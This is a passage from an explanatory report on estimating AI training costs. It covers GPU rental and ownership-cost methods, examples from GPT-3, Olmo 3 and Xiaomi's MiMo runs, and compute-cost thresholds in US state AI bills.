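The $2 figure matched the market in the last quarter of 2024, when SemiAnalysis put one-year H100 contracts at $1.90–2.10. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also assumed $2 that December when it priced the final run of its V3 model. A year later $2 was slightly too high, and by April 2026 it was too low. At a mid-range price of $2.40, the example run would cost $1.8 million.

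Some researchers now use much higher prices. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to the way other models learn, and estimated the price of testing every proposal with a real training run to show that it would cost too much. Each test run took about 45 GPU-hours on a B200, so the 25,600 runs in their example would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours. They priced each hour at $14.208, citing AWS's block prices, for a total of more than $16 million.

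That price is seven times the customary $2 for an H100, but a B200 is faster. Its peak speed is about 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, against 989 trillion for an H100. At equal utilisation, a B200 does the work of about 2.3 H100s, so paying $14.208 for one is equivalent to paying $6.25 for an H100, about three times the customary price. At $2 per H100-hour, the same work would have cost about $5 million.

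The remaining difference comes from the type of rental and the date. The $14.208 figure is a short-term block price from October 2026, 15% above AWS's August rate for the same chip. The H100 block price rose by the same percentage over that period, so the figure is probably the updated list price. Several Amazon employees co-wrote the paper, and Amazon presumably does not pay its own public rates, but an outside customer booking a block that month would have paid about this much.

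The hourly price determines whether a project looks affordable but has much less effect on which of two methods looks cheaper. In their paper's main comparison, Lin and colleagues report that their method cut the cost of generating training data by about a third, from $60,000 to $40,100. Nearly all of both figures is GPU time, so at the equivalent of $2 per H100-hour they would fall to roughly $19,000 and $13,000, and the saving would still be about 30%.

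A faster chip at a higher price saves money only if the training software can use the extra speed, so the adjustment for speed also depends on utilisation. At 40% of their peak speed, B200s would complete the example run in about 333,000 GPU-hours. That would cost $4.7 million at the October block price, close to the $4.5 million for H100s at AWS's price for the same month. But Reflection AI averaged only 18% on chips with the same peak speed when it pretrained Beam. At that rate, the run would take about 741,000 GPU-hours and cost $10.5 million.

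### Matching a price to a run

An estimator should look for the price the developer could have obtained when it arranged the computing, which may be months before the model's release. The price should be for the same chip, provider, date and contract length.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) describe Epoch AI's procedure in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They collected 90 cloud prices from 2015 to 2023. For each model, they looked for prices of the right chip from the most likely provider, such as Google Cloud for Google's models or Microsoft's Azure for OpenAI's. They estimated when the developer had arranged the hardware by subtracting the training time and two more months from the publication date. If they didn't know the training time, they assumed 33 days, the median of the known cases. They then chose the price closest to the estimated date. If they had no exact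 match, they used a substitute, such as the price of a similar chip.

For a model published on 1 December 2026 with an unknown training time, this procedure gives a date at the end of August. If the developer had rented H100s from AWS in short-term blocks, the price to use would be August's $5.191 rather than October's $5.970. Cottier and colleagues found that the two-month assumption hardly mattered, because they had few prices and those prices were stable. The assumption would matter more for models trained in 2026.

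By default they used the price for a three-year commitment, even though few developers need a cluster of one type for that long. They had asked cloud companies for a few quotes and found that prices were negotiable, sometimes far below the published ones. They judged that the three-year price was the closest, on average, to what developers would pay, even on shorter contracts. This judgment is reasonable, but it rests on a handful of quotes from a period when cloud companies were competing for customers. The three-year price may be too low for a year in which providers sold out.

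Historical prices are also useful for checking a company's own claims. The earlier calculation for DBRX implied about $3 per GPU-hour if the $20 million paid for three months of the whole cluster. SemiAnalysis' ranges for one-year contracts were $2.65–3.30 in late 2023 and $2.50–3.10 in early 2024, so $3 is plausible. The launch figure of $10 million for two months implies $2.26, which is below both ranges. Either Databricks got an unusually low price or the $10 million didn't cover the full cluster for two months.

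### The GPT-3 estimate

One of the best-known estimates made with the rental-price method is for OpenAI's GPT-3. In June 2020 Lambda, a company that sells and rents GPU machines, published an estimate of $4.6 million to train the model, and journalists and researchers have repeated that figure ever since.

Lambda started with the compute required for training, about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. It assumed a single V100, then a leading NVIDIA chip, running at its theoretical speed of 28 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, training would take 355 years, or about 3.1 million GPU-hours. Lambda multiplied those hours by the lowest price it could find for a three-year reservation, about $1.50 an hour.

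Lambda's estimate is low because it assumes 100% utilisation and the price of a long contract. At the 30% utilisation that Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming, the same calculation gives more than 10 million GPU-hours and about $15 million. A shorter contract would also have raised the price. Lambda presented its figure as the cost of the run under ideal conditions, but later accounts often treat it as what OpenAI paid.

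Cottier and colleagues later estimated about $4 million for the hardware used in developing GPT-3. This agrees with Lambda's estimate mostly by coincidence, because Lambda calculated the rent for one perfectly efficient run, while Cottier and colleagues calculated the value the hardware lost over the whole project, including experiments.

### Rental prices as a legal test

Lawmakers have used the rental-price method to decide which AI models a law should cover. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Until 2027, it would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. The bill would also have covered versions made by further training a covered model, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25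 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost of $100 million. It defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average published US cloud prices when training began. It set a lower threshold of $5 million for models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

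A standard price is useful to lawmakers because it gives two developers that do the same training on the same chips the same legal cost, even if one owns its chips and the other rents them. A company can't avoid the law by negotiating a discount or by counting only its electricity. But the legal cost may be far from what anyone spent.

The $100 million threshold would have excluded almost no models trained on H100s that exceeded the 10^26-operation threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $100 million at $1.42 per hour and $140 million at $2. Even when prices were lowest, in late 2025, most one-year contracts cost more than $1.42 per hour.

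Newer chips would have made the cost test matter more, because they do more arithmetic per dollar when prices are low. On B200s at 40% utilisation, the same 10^26 operations take about 31 million GPU-hours and cost $100 million at $3.24 per hour. SemiAnalysis' index for the B200 was $3.68 in April 2026, which gives $114 million. EconoTimes' figure of $9.52 in late November gives $294 million. The cost of an identical run under the test would have more than doubled in seven months, while a modest fall in prices after April, to below $3.24, would have exempted it. Neither text specified a contract length or provider type for the average price, and both left the developer to make a reasonable assessment.

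Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Later laws have dropped the cost test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, but places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the spending test with a revenue test. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also counts operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more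 than 10^25 operations.

Revenue is more practical to use than a rental estimate because it already appears in a company's accounts. But it measures the size of the company, whereas the $100 million test was meant to measure the model. The example run used 1.08 × 10^24 operations, which is below all of these thresholds.

### How well the method works

The rental-price method needs only a count of GPU-hours and an hourly price, so outsiders can use it for models whose developers disclose very little. The rental price also covers much of what an owner would have to add up separately, including electricity, cooling, the building, repairs and usually the network between servers.

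Cottier and colleagues tested their estimates on two models whose developers had published independent evidence of both cost and computing. One was OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Meta's training log records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total. The rental estimate was $1.5 million, about 25% too low. Meta used 992 NVIDIA A100 chips, so its rate was about $2.52 per GPU-hour, while the estimate implies about $1.90. The researchers thought the cluster had probably cost more per hour than the number of GPUs suggested, or that the $2,500 was only approximate.

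The other was BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters from a large international collaboration. Its final run took about 1.16 million A100-hours, and the rental estimate was $1.99 million. The reported budget was about $3 million, which also covered experiments and smaller models. The final run used 37% of the project's energy. If it used the same share of the budget, it cost about $1.2 million, and the rental estimate was roughly 65% too high.

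This test can't establish how accurate the method is, because it covers only two cases and their errors are in opposite directions. But it suggests that an estimate based on a known number of GPU-hours can still be wrong by a quarter or more because of the price alone. Uncertainty about utilisation adds to this.

The reason to expect an overestimate is clearer for the largest developers. Rent includes the provider's profit and the cost of hours when the chips have no customer. A developer that owns its hardware avoids these costs, and one that rents at very large scale can negotiate them down. Across the models Cottier and colleagues studied, rental estimates averaged about twice the ownership costs. They therefore prefer the ownership-cost method for individual frontier models when there is enough information to use it.

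A rental price can still make sense for a developer that owns its chips, because training a model on them means giving up the rent other customers would have paid during that time. Economists call this an opportunity cost, and in a shortage it can be much higher than the cost of wear on the hardware. At the late-November price of $2.95, an owner that used its H100s for the example run would have given up about $2.2 million in rent, provided that it could have found customers for the whole cluster at that price. This figure can help a company decide whether to train a model or rent out its chips, but it doesn't measure what the company spent.

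## What does counting the cost day by day show?

A developer who is already paying for a cluster doesn't need a formula to find out what training costs. The team can write down the cost of the cluster each day and add up the days:

Daily cost = chips reserved × 24 hours × price per GPU-hour

At the usual rate of $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 1,024 chips costs $2,048 an hour, or $49,152 a day. The developer pays this whether the chips are training, restarting after a crash or waiting for someone to choose the next experiment.

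Counting day by day uses the same multiplication as the rental-price method but includes more hours. It counts every hour from the start of the rental to its end, rather than only the training hours given by a formula. The example run needs about 758,000 GPU-hours, or 30.8 days on 1,024 chips, so it would cost $1.5 million if the cluster never stopped. Each day of delay adds about 3% to that cost.

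### What to log

Each day's log entry needs the number of chips reserved, including any that sat idle, their price, and the day's progress, which in pretraining means tokens processed. After a crash, the run resumes from the latest saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. If the cluster had processed 20 billion tokens since then, it has to process them again, and the log should count them only once as progress.

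For every stop, the team should record the cause, when it began and when the run was back at full speed. Getting back to full speed can take longer than the repair, as it usually did when Reflection AI pretrained Beam.

Evaluation should have its own line in the budget. Teams test checkpoints on benchmarks to see whether a run is going well and decide which version to keep. This uses chips but adds no training tokens, so it is easy to leave out.

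### Forecasting the final bill

The log lets a team forecast the bill for pretraining, because the number of tokens is known in advance:

Final bill ≈ spending so far × (planned tokens ÷ finished tokens)

Suppose that after ten days the example run has finished 1.6 trillion of its 6 trillion tokens and the developer has spent $491,520. At that rate, the full run would cost about $1.84 million and take 37.5 days, compared with the planned $1.5 million and 30.8 days.

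This forecast assumes that the remaining days will go as badly as the first ten. At full speed the cluster would have finished 1.6 trillion tokens in 8.2 days, so the run has lost about 1.8 days. If the team has fixed the cause and loses no more time, the remaining tokens will take 22.6 days and the bill will be about $1.6 million. The range is therefore $1.6–1.84 million, and the team can use the logged causes of the stops to judge which end is more likely.

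The forecast covers only pretraining. The team has to budget separately for post-training and evaluation, which are harder to predict.

### The Olmo 3 record

The Allen Institute for AI published an unusually detailed account of this kind for Olmo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model is close in size to the example run and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. They put the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour.

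The table divides the 56 days by stage and charges each day at the full $49,152.

| Stage | Days | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 512 chips | 9.5 | $467,000 |
| Pretraining on 1,024 chips | 35 | $1,720,000 |
| Midtraining | 1.5 | $74,000 |
| Long-context training | 1 | $49,000 |
| Post-training | 9 | $442,000 |
| Total | 56 | $2,752,000 |

Midtraining is a short extra stage of training on higher-quality text, with more mathematics and code. The team ran it twice in parallel, on 512 chips each, and merged the resulting models. Long-context training then taught the model to handle longer documents. Ettinger and colleagues count both stages within 47 days of pretraining.

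During the nine days of post-training, unlike in pretraining, the team ran each stage several times with different settings. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The team tried four learning rates at once, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours. Evaluating, merging and confirming the results took about another 12 hours. Applying a formula to a single fine-tuning run would have left out three quarters of the chips and all of the evaluation.

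Preference tuning came next, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A full set of trial runs needed only about 18 hours, with 64 chips per run, but unstable hardware spread the work over several days. Reinforcement learning took about five days, and the team lost at least one of them to stability problems. At the full daily rate, one lost day cost about as much as the entire long-context stage.

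Ettinger and colleagues reported elapsed time because they thought it gave a more representative picture than the usual single dollar figure. A figure based only on pretraining hours leaves out the trial runs in post-training and the repeated evaluations between stages, which they describe as significant.

Elapsed time also stays useful when prices change, because a reader can recalculate the cost from just the number of days, the number of chips and the new price. The 56 days on 1,024 chips would have cost $3.3 million at $2.40 per chip-hour, a mid-range contract price in April 2026.

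But elapsed time can also overstate the cost of a model. The $2.75 million includes all 1,024 chips for the first 9.5 days, although pretraining used only 512 of them. The other 512 account for about $233,000. Ettinger and colleagues say the cluster was dedicated to Olmo 3, a family that also includes a model with 7 billion parameters, so those chips may have been used for something else.

### Plan against record

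Pretraining the 32B Olmo 3 model took about 25% more GPU-hours than its reported training speed implies. Ettinger and colleagues report a speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, which they equate to 41% utilisation. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens need about 779,000 GPU-hours. The logged pretraining days, 9.5 on 512 chips and 35 on 1,024, come to about 977,000 GPU-hours.

| Way of counting | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
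|---|---|---|
| 6ND rule at 41% utilisation | 723,000 | $1.45 million |
| Measured speed, no interruptions | 779,000 | $1.56 million |
| Logged days of main pretraining, chips in use | 977,000 | $1.95 million |
| All 56 days, all 1,024 chips | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |

The last figure is nearly twice the first, for the same model at the same price. The small gap between the first two rows probably comes from attention, which the 6ND rule leaves out. The gap between the second and third rows is lost time, about eight days of the whole cluster, or $395,000. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the logged days include all restarts after crashes and other engineering problems that kept the run below full speed.

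If the example run lost time at the same rate, it would need about 950,000 GPU-hours instead of 758,000. It would take nearly 39 days and cost $1.9 million. This is probably a better budget than $1.5 million for a team of similar experience, though it is based on one run and still excludes post-training.

### How often large runs stop

Developers have kept records of interruptions since at least 2021, when Meta trained OPT-175B. Meta's team restarted that run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures and replaced more than 100 servers. The logged hours cost $1.98 million and amount to about 33 days, but the work took roughly two months. Reserving the hardware for the full two months at the same rate would have cost about $3.6 million.

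BLOOM's developers reported one or two GPU failures a week while training the model on 384 GPUs in 2022. They kept spare servers ready and saved a checkpoint every three hours, so an average crash lost about an hour and a half of work. Software bugs and a full disk stopped training for five to ten hours at a time.

Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) covers a much larger cluster of 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days of pretraining, the run stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unplanned, or about one every three hours. The run was still productive more than 90% of the time because software handled nearly all the restarts without human help.

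Interruptions cost more on larger clusters for two reasons. A cluster with twice as many chips has about twice as many failures per hour, and each failure halts twice as many chips. At $2 per chip-hour, an hour of downtime costs $2,048 on 1,024 chips and $32,768 on 16,384.

On a cluster of 1,024 chips, Llama 3's failure rate would mean one unplanned stop about every two days. If each stop lost an hour, the run would lose only about 2% of its time, which is too little to explain the 25% gap in Olmo 3's pretraining. Either Olmo 3's cluster was much less reliable, or most of the gap came from long recoveries and periods of slow running. A count of crashes wouldn't show long recoveries or slow running, so it's worth also logging when the run returns to full speed.

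### A public record of reinforcement learning

In September 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi was using reinforcement learning to train two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Its MiMo team set up a public web page that showed figures directly from the training logs, including the compute cost so far, as described in TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026).

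Each training step began with 1,568 tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, for a total of about 25,000 attempts, and the software then updated the parameters. *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, includes a snapshot from 17 September, when the two models together were costing about $30,900 an hour. The lower half of the table is calculated from this snapshot.

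| | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 42 billion | 15 billion |
| Steps finished | 12 | 17 |
| Cost so far | $806,349 | $354,499 |
| Tokens so far | 25.1 billion | 40.5 billion |
| Cost per step | $67,200 | $20,900 |
| Cost per attempt | $2.68 | $0.83 |
| Cost per million tokens | $32.13 | $8.75 |

Pro cost 3.7 times as much per token as Flash, although it has only 2.8 times as many active parameters. Both cost far more per token than pretraining. Olmo 3's main pretraining cost about 36 cents per million tokens at $2 per GPU-hour, and Flash cost about 25 times as much with fewer than half as many active parameters. Xiaomi may have assumed a different price per chip, but that probably explains at most a small part of the difference.

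Most of the difference comes from work other than training on the tokens. Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), divides Pro's cost into 43.8% for generating the attempts, 43.5% for training on them and 12.7% for grading them. An estimate of the training alone would have left out more than half the cost.

### How a forecast from the snapshot turned out

Both runs ended after 30 steps, so a forecast from the snapshot can be checked against the final costs. Multiplying the cost per step by 30 gives $2.02 million for Pro and $0.63 million for Flash, or $2.64 million together. The final costs were $2.62 million for Pro and $0.85 million for Flash, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). Xiaomi's own report rounds them to $2.6 million and $0.9 million. The total of $3.47 million was 31% above the forecast.

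The forecast fails because later steps cost more. Pro's first 12 steps cost an average of $67,200 each, and its last 18 cost about $101,000 each. Flash's cost per step rose from $20,900 to about $38,000.

Longer attempts explain much of this increase. Pro averaged about 2.1 billion tokens per step up to the snapshot, while Xiaomi's report gives 2.7–3.7 billion for the run. At the snapshot's cost per token, the money spent on Pro's last 18 steps would have paid for about 3.1 billion tokens per step, within that range. The same calculation for Flash gives about 4.4 billion, above the range, so Flash's cost per token probably rose as well. Interruptions are one likely reason. Late in the run, Flash's longer attempts overflowed the memory of the servers that packed them into batches, which stopped the run.

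The hourly cost was much steadier than the cost per step. In a slightly later snapshot, reported in 中国宁波网's *每小时成本超3万美元！沉寂半年后小米罗福莉直播大模型训练过程*, Pro had cost $890,000 after 43 hours and Flash $397,000 after 38 hours, or about $20,700 and $10,400 an hour. Since the earlier snapshot, both costs had risen by about four hours' worth at these rates, as they would with a fixed number of chips at a fixed price.

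At $20,700 an hour, Pro's final cost corresponds to about 127 hours, or 5.3 days. TechNode reported that the 30 steps took less than six days. To forecast the cost of reinforcement learning, a team should therefore multiply the hourly cost by the expected duration, allowing for steps that slow down as the attempts grow longer, rather than rely on a count of finished steps.

The price per GPU-hour that Xiaomi assumed can't be worked out from the hourly cost alone. Xiaomi's report describes runs on thousands of GPUs. Pro's $20,700 an hour would pay for about 10,300 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, or about 3,500 at $6. Both numbers fit the report's description, and TechNode's figures don't include a price per GPU-hour. The $3.47 million is therefore useful for comparing Xiaomi's steps and models with one another, but hard to compare with another company's bill.

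### Deciding whether to continue

A running record of cost also helps a team decide when to stop. Xiaomi's page showed spending alongside scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. Pro started at 58.4, had reached 63.7 in the snapshot and finished at 72.6. Its score rose by about 0.66 points for every $100,000 spent before the snapshot and 0.49 afterwards.

Flash's returns fell much faster. Its score rose from 48.7 to 60.8 on the first $354,000, or 3.4 points per $100,000, and then to 65.7 at about one point per $100,000. Scores fluctuated between checkpoints, so these rates are rough, but they suggest that stopping Flash at step 17 would have kept about 70% of the improvement for about 40% of the money. Whether the last five points were worth nearly $500,000 depends on what Xiaomi expected to earn from a better model, but a team can consider that before spending the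 money only if it keeps a running record.

### What restarts did to the Xiaomi runs

Xiaomi's report lists the causes of the interruptions during the 30 steps. Most of the infrastructure failures were memory errors on GPUs. The team restarted Pro after step 14 because it could not reach the grading model over the network, and restarted Flash after step 15 when the software managing the cybersecurity tasks crashed. In another type of failure, one group of chips received more than 30 times the average share of tokens and ran out of memory. This can happen in mixture-of-experts models, where the load on each expert depends on the text.

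Recovering from a restart also takes longer in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. During a run, thousands of attempts are in progress at any time, and many are nearly finished when each step begins. Right after a restart, no attempts are in progress. Xiaomi found that collecting the first batch then took about 1.8 times as long as in continuous running. The team shortened the wait by reusing some attempts the model had completed before the stop.

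Xiaomi's software used completed attempts to predict how much memory new ones would need. Short attempts finish first, so just after a restart the prediction was too low. The software then started too many attempts at once and ran out of memory, which could cause another stop.

### What a daily record leaves out

A daily record leaves out any work done before it starts or after it ends. After the 56 days, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. That used about 113,000 more GPU-hours, or $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and raised the total by 8%. The $2.75 million figure covers only the earlier model.

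The record of the Xiaomi runs began much later in development and excludes pretraining, in which Pro processed 30 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, with 40% utilisation on H100s, pretraining would take about 5.3 million GPU-hours and cost $10.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pro's reinforcement learning therefore probably made up a fifth or less of the final run's cost. The public page called the reinforcement learning cost the training cost, so readers could easily have missed that it left out pretraining. 虎嗅's *一边烧钱，一边降价，大模型靠什么赚钱？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, scaled the hourly figure up to nearly 5 million yuan a day and compared it with Xiaomi's low prices for users, but gave no figure for pretraining.

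Both records leave out earlier experiments. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger model, so the 56 days include little trial and error outside post-training. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo team, said that research into scaling up reinforcement learning had taken her team almost half a year. If that research had used a tenth as many chips as the final runs throughout that time, it would have cost about $13 million, nearly four times the published total.

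In one experiment, Xiaomi compared two runs of Pro that differed only in whether the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts could keep changing. When it could, the work gradually became concentrated in a few experts over the first 20 steps. If that run used the same batch size as the final one, 20 steps at the snapshot's cost would have come to about $1.3 million, half the cost of the final run. The result protected the final run from the same fault, but the $2.62 million doesn't include the experiment's cost.

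Neither total includes salaries or data. Luo described a team of dozens of people, according to 凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026). The team also built thousands of practice environments for the model, bought some of its coding tasks from outside suppliers and collected others from Xiaomi employees. A team can add these expenses to its own log, but outsiders cannot work them out from the daily cost of the chips.

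## What does a run cost on hardware the developer owns?

When a developer owns its chips, a run costs the value the machines lose during the run plus the price of the electricity they use.

Cottier and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Stanford University, turned this idea into the ownership-cost method, which builds up the cost of a run from the price of a single chip.

### From one chip to a share of the cluster

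A chip needs a server and a network before it can train a large model, so the first step adds a share of both:

Cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of the server's price, including ordinary processors, memory, the links between the chips and the manufacturer's markup. Cottier and colleagues found it by comparing the price of NVIDIA's eight-chip servers with the price of eight separate chips. For three older NVIDIA chips, the ratio was 1.54 (P100), 1.69 (V100) and 1.66 (A100). For chips without a known ratio, they used the average. When they knew a server's price, they divided it by the number of chips and skipped this factor.

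The factor of 1.23 covers the network between servers. In NVIDIA's reference design for an H100 cluster, the network makes up about 19% of the total cost. The servers make up the other 81%, so the total is 100 ÷ 81, or about 1.23, times the cost of the servers. The network's share is 20% for clusters of 4,096 chips or more, which need an extra layer of switches.

Together the two factors double the price of a chip. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. At the 2025 price, a chip and its share of the cluster cost about $52,000. The factor of 1.64 may be too high for this chip, because one cost breakdown of NVIDIA's H100 server implies a ratio of about 1.4, which would give $45,000. The example run uses a round $40,000, so its hardware cost is, if anything, low for new machines.

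### How much value a run uses up

New chips do more arithmetic per dollar, which lowers what buyers will pay for old ones. Cottier and colleagues took the speed of this improvement from earlier research, which put it at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and 10^0.14 is 1.38, so a dollar buys 38% more performance each year. A year-old chip must then sell for about 72% of its original price to be as good a deal as a new one:

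Value at the start of training = cost when new ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

The next formula gives the part of that value which the run uses up:

Hardware cost = value at the start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

A year has 8,760 hours, so the middle term converts GPU-hours into chip-years. The 0.322 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10, and it is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value at any given moment. The loss over a full year is 28% rather than 32% because the rate applies to a value that keeps shrinking. The method uses GPU-hours because outsiders can estimate them more reliably than they can estimate the number of chips and the length of the run separately.

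The example run takes 758,000 GPU-hours, or 86.5 chip-years. If its chips are new and cost $40,000 each, including their share of the cluster, the hardware cost is $40,000 × 86.5 × 0.322, or about $1.1 million. For 1,024 chips over 31 days, the exact exponential formula gives $1.10 million and the shortcut gives $1.12 million, so the shortcut adds little error for runs of ordinary length.

### Adding electricity

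The paper's energy formula multiplies five numbers:

Energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average share of rated power × PUE × GPU-hours

Rated power, the most that hardware is designed to draw, should be the server's rating, because the chips are only part of the load. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but NVIDIA rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPU servers draw 75% of their rating on average during training. Multiplying by power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for the power that a data centre uses for cooling and distributing electricity. Cottier and colleagues used a PUE of 1.1 for the data centres of the largest technology companies and 1.25 for others.

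The formula still omits the small amount of power used by the switches between servers, because it multiplies only the servers' power by the building's overhead. Epoch AI separates the power used by chips, by servers, by all computing equipment and by the whole building, and counts the switches only in the last two.

With a PUE of 1.25, the example run uses about 906,000 kilowatt-hours. Epoch AI takes 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour as a typical price for US data centres. At that price, the electricity costs about $76,000, or 10 cents per GPU-hour. The hardware costs $1.47 per GPU-hour, which brings the total to $1.57 per GPU-hour, or $1.19 million for the run. Renting the same hours costs $1.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour and $1.8 million at $2.40.

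| Component | Example run | Share | Average share in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $553,000 | 46% | 44% |
| Other server parts | $354,000 | 30% | 29% |
| Network between servers | $209,000 | 18% | 17% |
| Electricity | $76,000 | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives the average split that Cottier and colleagues report for the frontier models they studied. The two splits agree mainly because both come from the same factors. The researchers assumed the same network share for every cluster and based the server factor on only three comparisons, so the averages don't show that developers spent 17% on networks. Only the electricity share varies much from model to model, and doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of the example run by only 6%.

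### Pricing chips that Google didn't sell

Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs. For years it rented them out but didn't sell them, so they had no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues made a low and a high estimate of each version's price and combined the two.

The low estimate of what a TPU costs Google is the cost of manufacturing it. The calculation starts from an estimate that an H100 cluster costs NVIDIA $8,665 per chip to make, then scales that figure by the TPU's performance. The fourth version of the TPU, from 2021, has 28% of the H100's performance. The same performance cost more in 2021, so the calculation also multiplies by 1.48, which gives about $3,570. Subtracting the cost of the other server parts leaves about $2,200 for the chip. This is probably too low, because it excludes the cost of designing the chip and of working with Broadcom, which helps Google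 produce it. Google also makes fewer chips than NVIDIA, which raises the cost of each one.

The high estimate is what a buyer would have paid for an NVIDIA chip of the same performance, about $12,100. That price includes a markup that Google doesn't pay on its own chips.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 5.5. Cottier and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), about $5,200. The estimates for the other TPU versions were also slightly more than $5,000.

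For GPUs, the paper's 90% range is 0.5 to 2 times the estimate for the cost of buying a cluster and 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for the cost of a run. For TPUs, the ranges are 0.2 to 4 times for a cluster and 0.2 to 5 times for a run. By the GPU range, the example run could cost between about $0.4 million and $4.8 million, though much of that spread comes from uncertainty about GPU-hours, which a developer would know.

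Google and Broadcom have recently begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, according to Epoch AI. Published sale prices would replace the guess behind the high estimate, but an owner's cost should be based on what a TPU costs Google, which those prices wouldn't establish.

### Why the cluster costs so much more than the run

The 1,024 chips for the example run would cost about $41 million to buy, about 37 times the hardware cost charged to the run. Cottier and colleagues found that purchase costs were 10 to 100 times the amount charged to a single run. For GPT-4, the purchase cost was $800 million and the amount charged to the run was $40 million.

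The ratio of the hardware's purchase price to the value it loses during a run depends mainly on how long the run lasts. By the linear formula, new hardware loses about 1% of its value in 11 days and 10% in 113 days, so the ratio falls from about 100 to 10 between those run lengths. The ratio is higher for older hardware. For a 33-day run, the median in the paper, it is 34 for new chips and 65 for chips that have been available for two years, because those have already lost nearly half their value.

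A developer that also owns its building must pay even more upfront. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for the building, power equipment, land and construction. At $14 billion per gigawatt, housing the 1,024 chips would add about $18 million.

### Do chips lose 28% of their value a year?

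Second-hand prices are the most direct test of this assumption. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a working cluster of 128 V100s from used parts and collected prices for old chips, mostly from eBay. The table compares the March 2026 prices with those the 0.14 rate predicts. It counts a chip's age from 90 days after release, as Cottier and colleagues do, and uses Epoch AI's 2023 price for a new H100.

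| Chip | Price when new | Used price, March 2026 | Value kept | Value kept at the 0.14 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | $30,000 | $18,500 | 62% | 35% |
| A100, 40 GB (2020) | $12,000 | $1,900 | 16% | 16% |
| V100, 16 GB (2018) | $10,000 | $60 | 0.6% | 9% |

The rate is almost exactly right for the A100, much too fast for the H100 and much too slow for the V100. Chips seem to hold their value for a few years and then lose it quickly. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve with this shape, which implies that the V100 kept 97% of its value after one year, 61% after three and 18% after five. The early part of the curve is an extrapolation, because data centres rarely sell chips in bulk until the chips are three or four years old.

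If the curve is roughly right, the method overstates the hardware cost of runs on new chips and understates it for runs on old ones. The H100 lost about 14% of its value a year on average up to March 2026. At that rate, the example run would use up about $0.5 million of hardware value instead of $1.1 million.

Progress in new chips suggests a faster rate than 0.14. Epoch AI found that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, or 45% without adjusting for inflation. Applying the 45% to the example run raises its hardware cost to $1.3 million. But the improvement was uneven, at only about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, took over. A constant yearly rate can't describe an H100 that had almost no better competition for a year and a half before much better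 chips took over.

Cottier and colleagues tested other rates on their own models. A rate of 0.10 lowered the average cost by 15%, and 0.18 raised it by 10%. The effect is small because a faster rate also lowers the value of older hardware at the start of training, which partly cancels the larger loss during the run. New chips have no earlier loss of value to offset this, so the hardware cost of the example run varies more, from $0.8 million at 0.10 to $1.4 million at 0.18.

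### What company accounts assume

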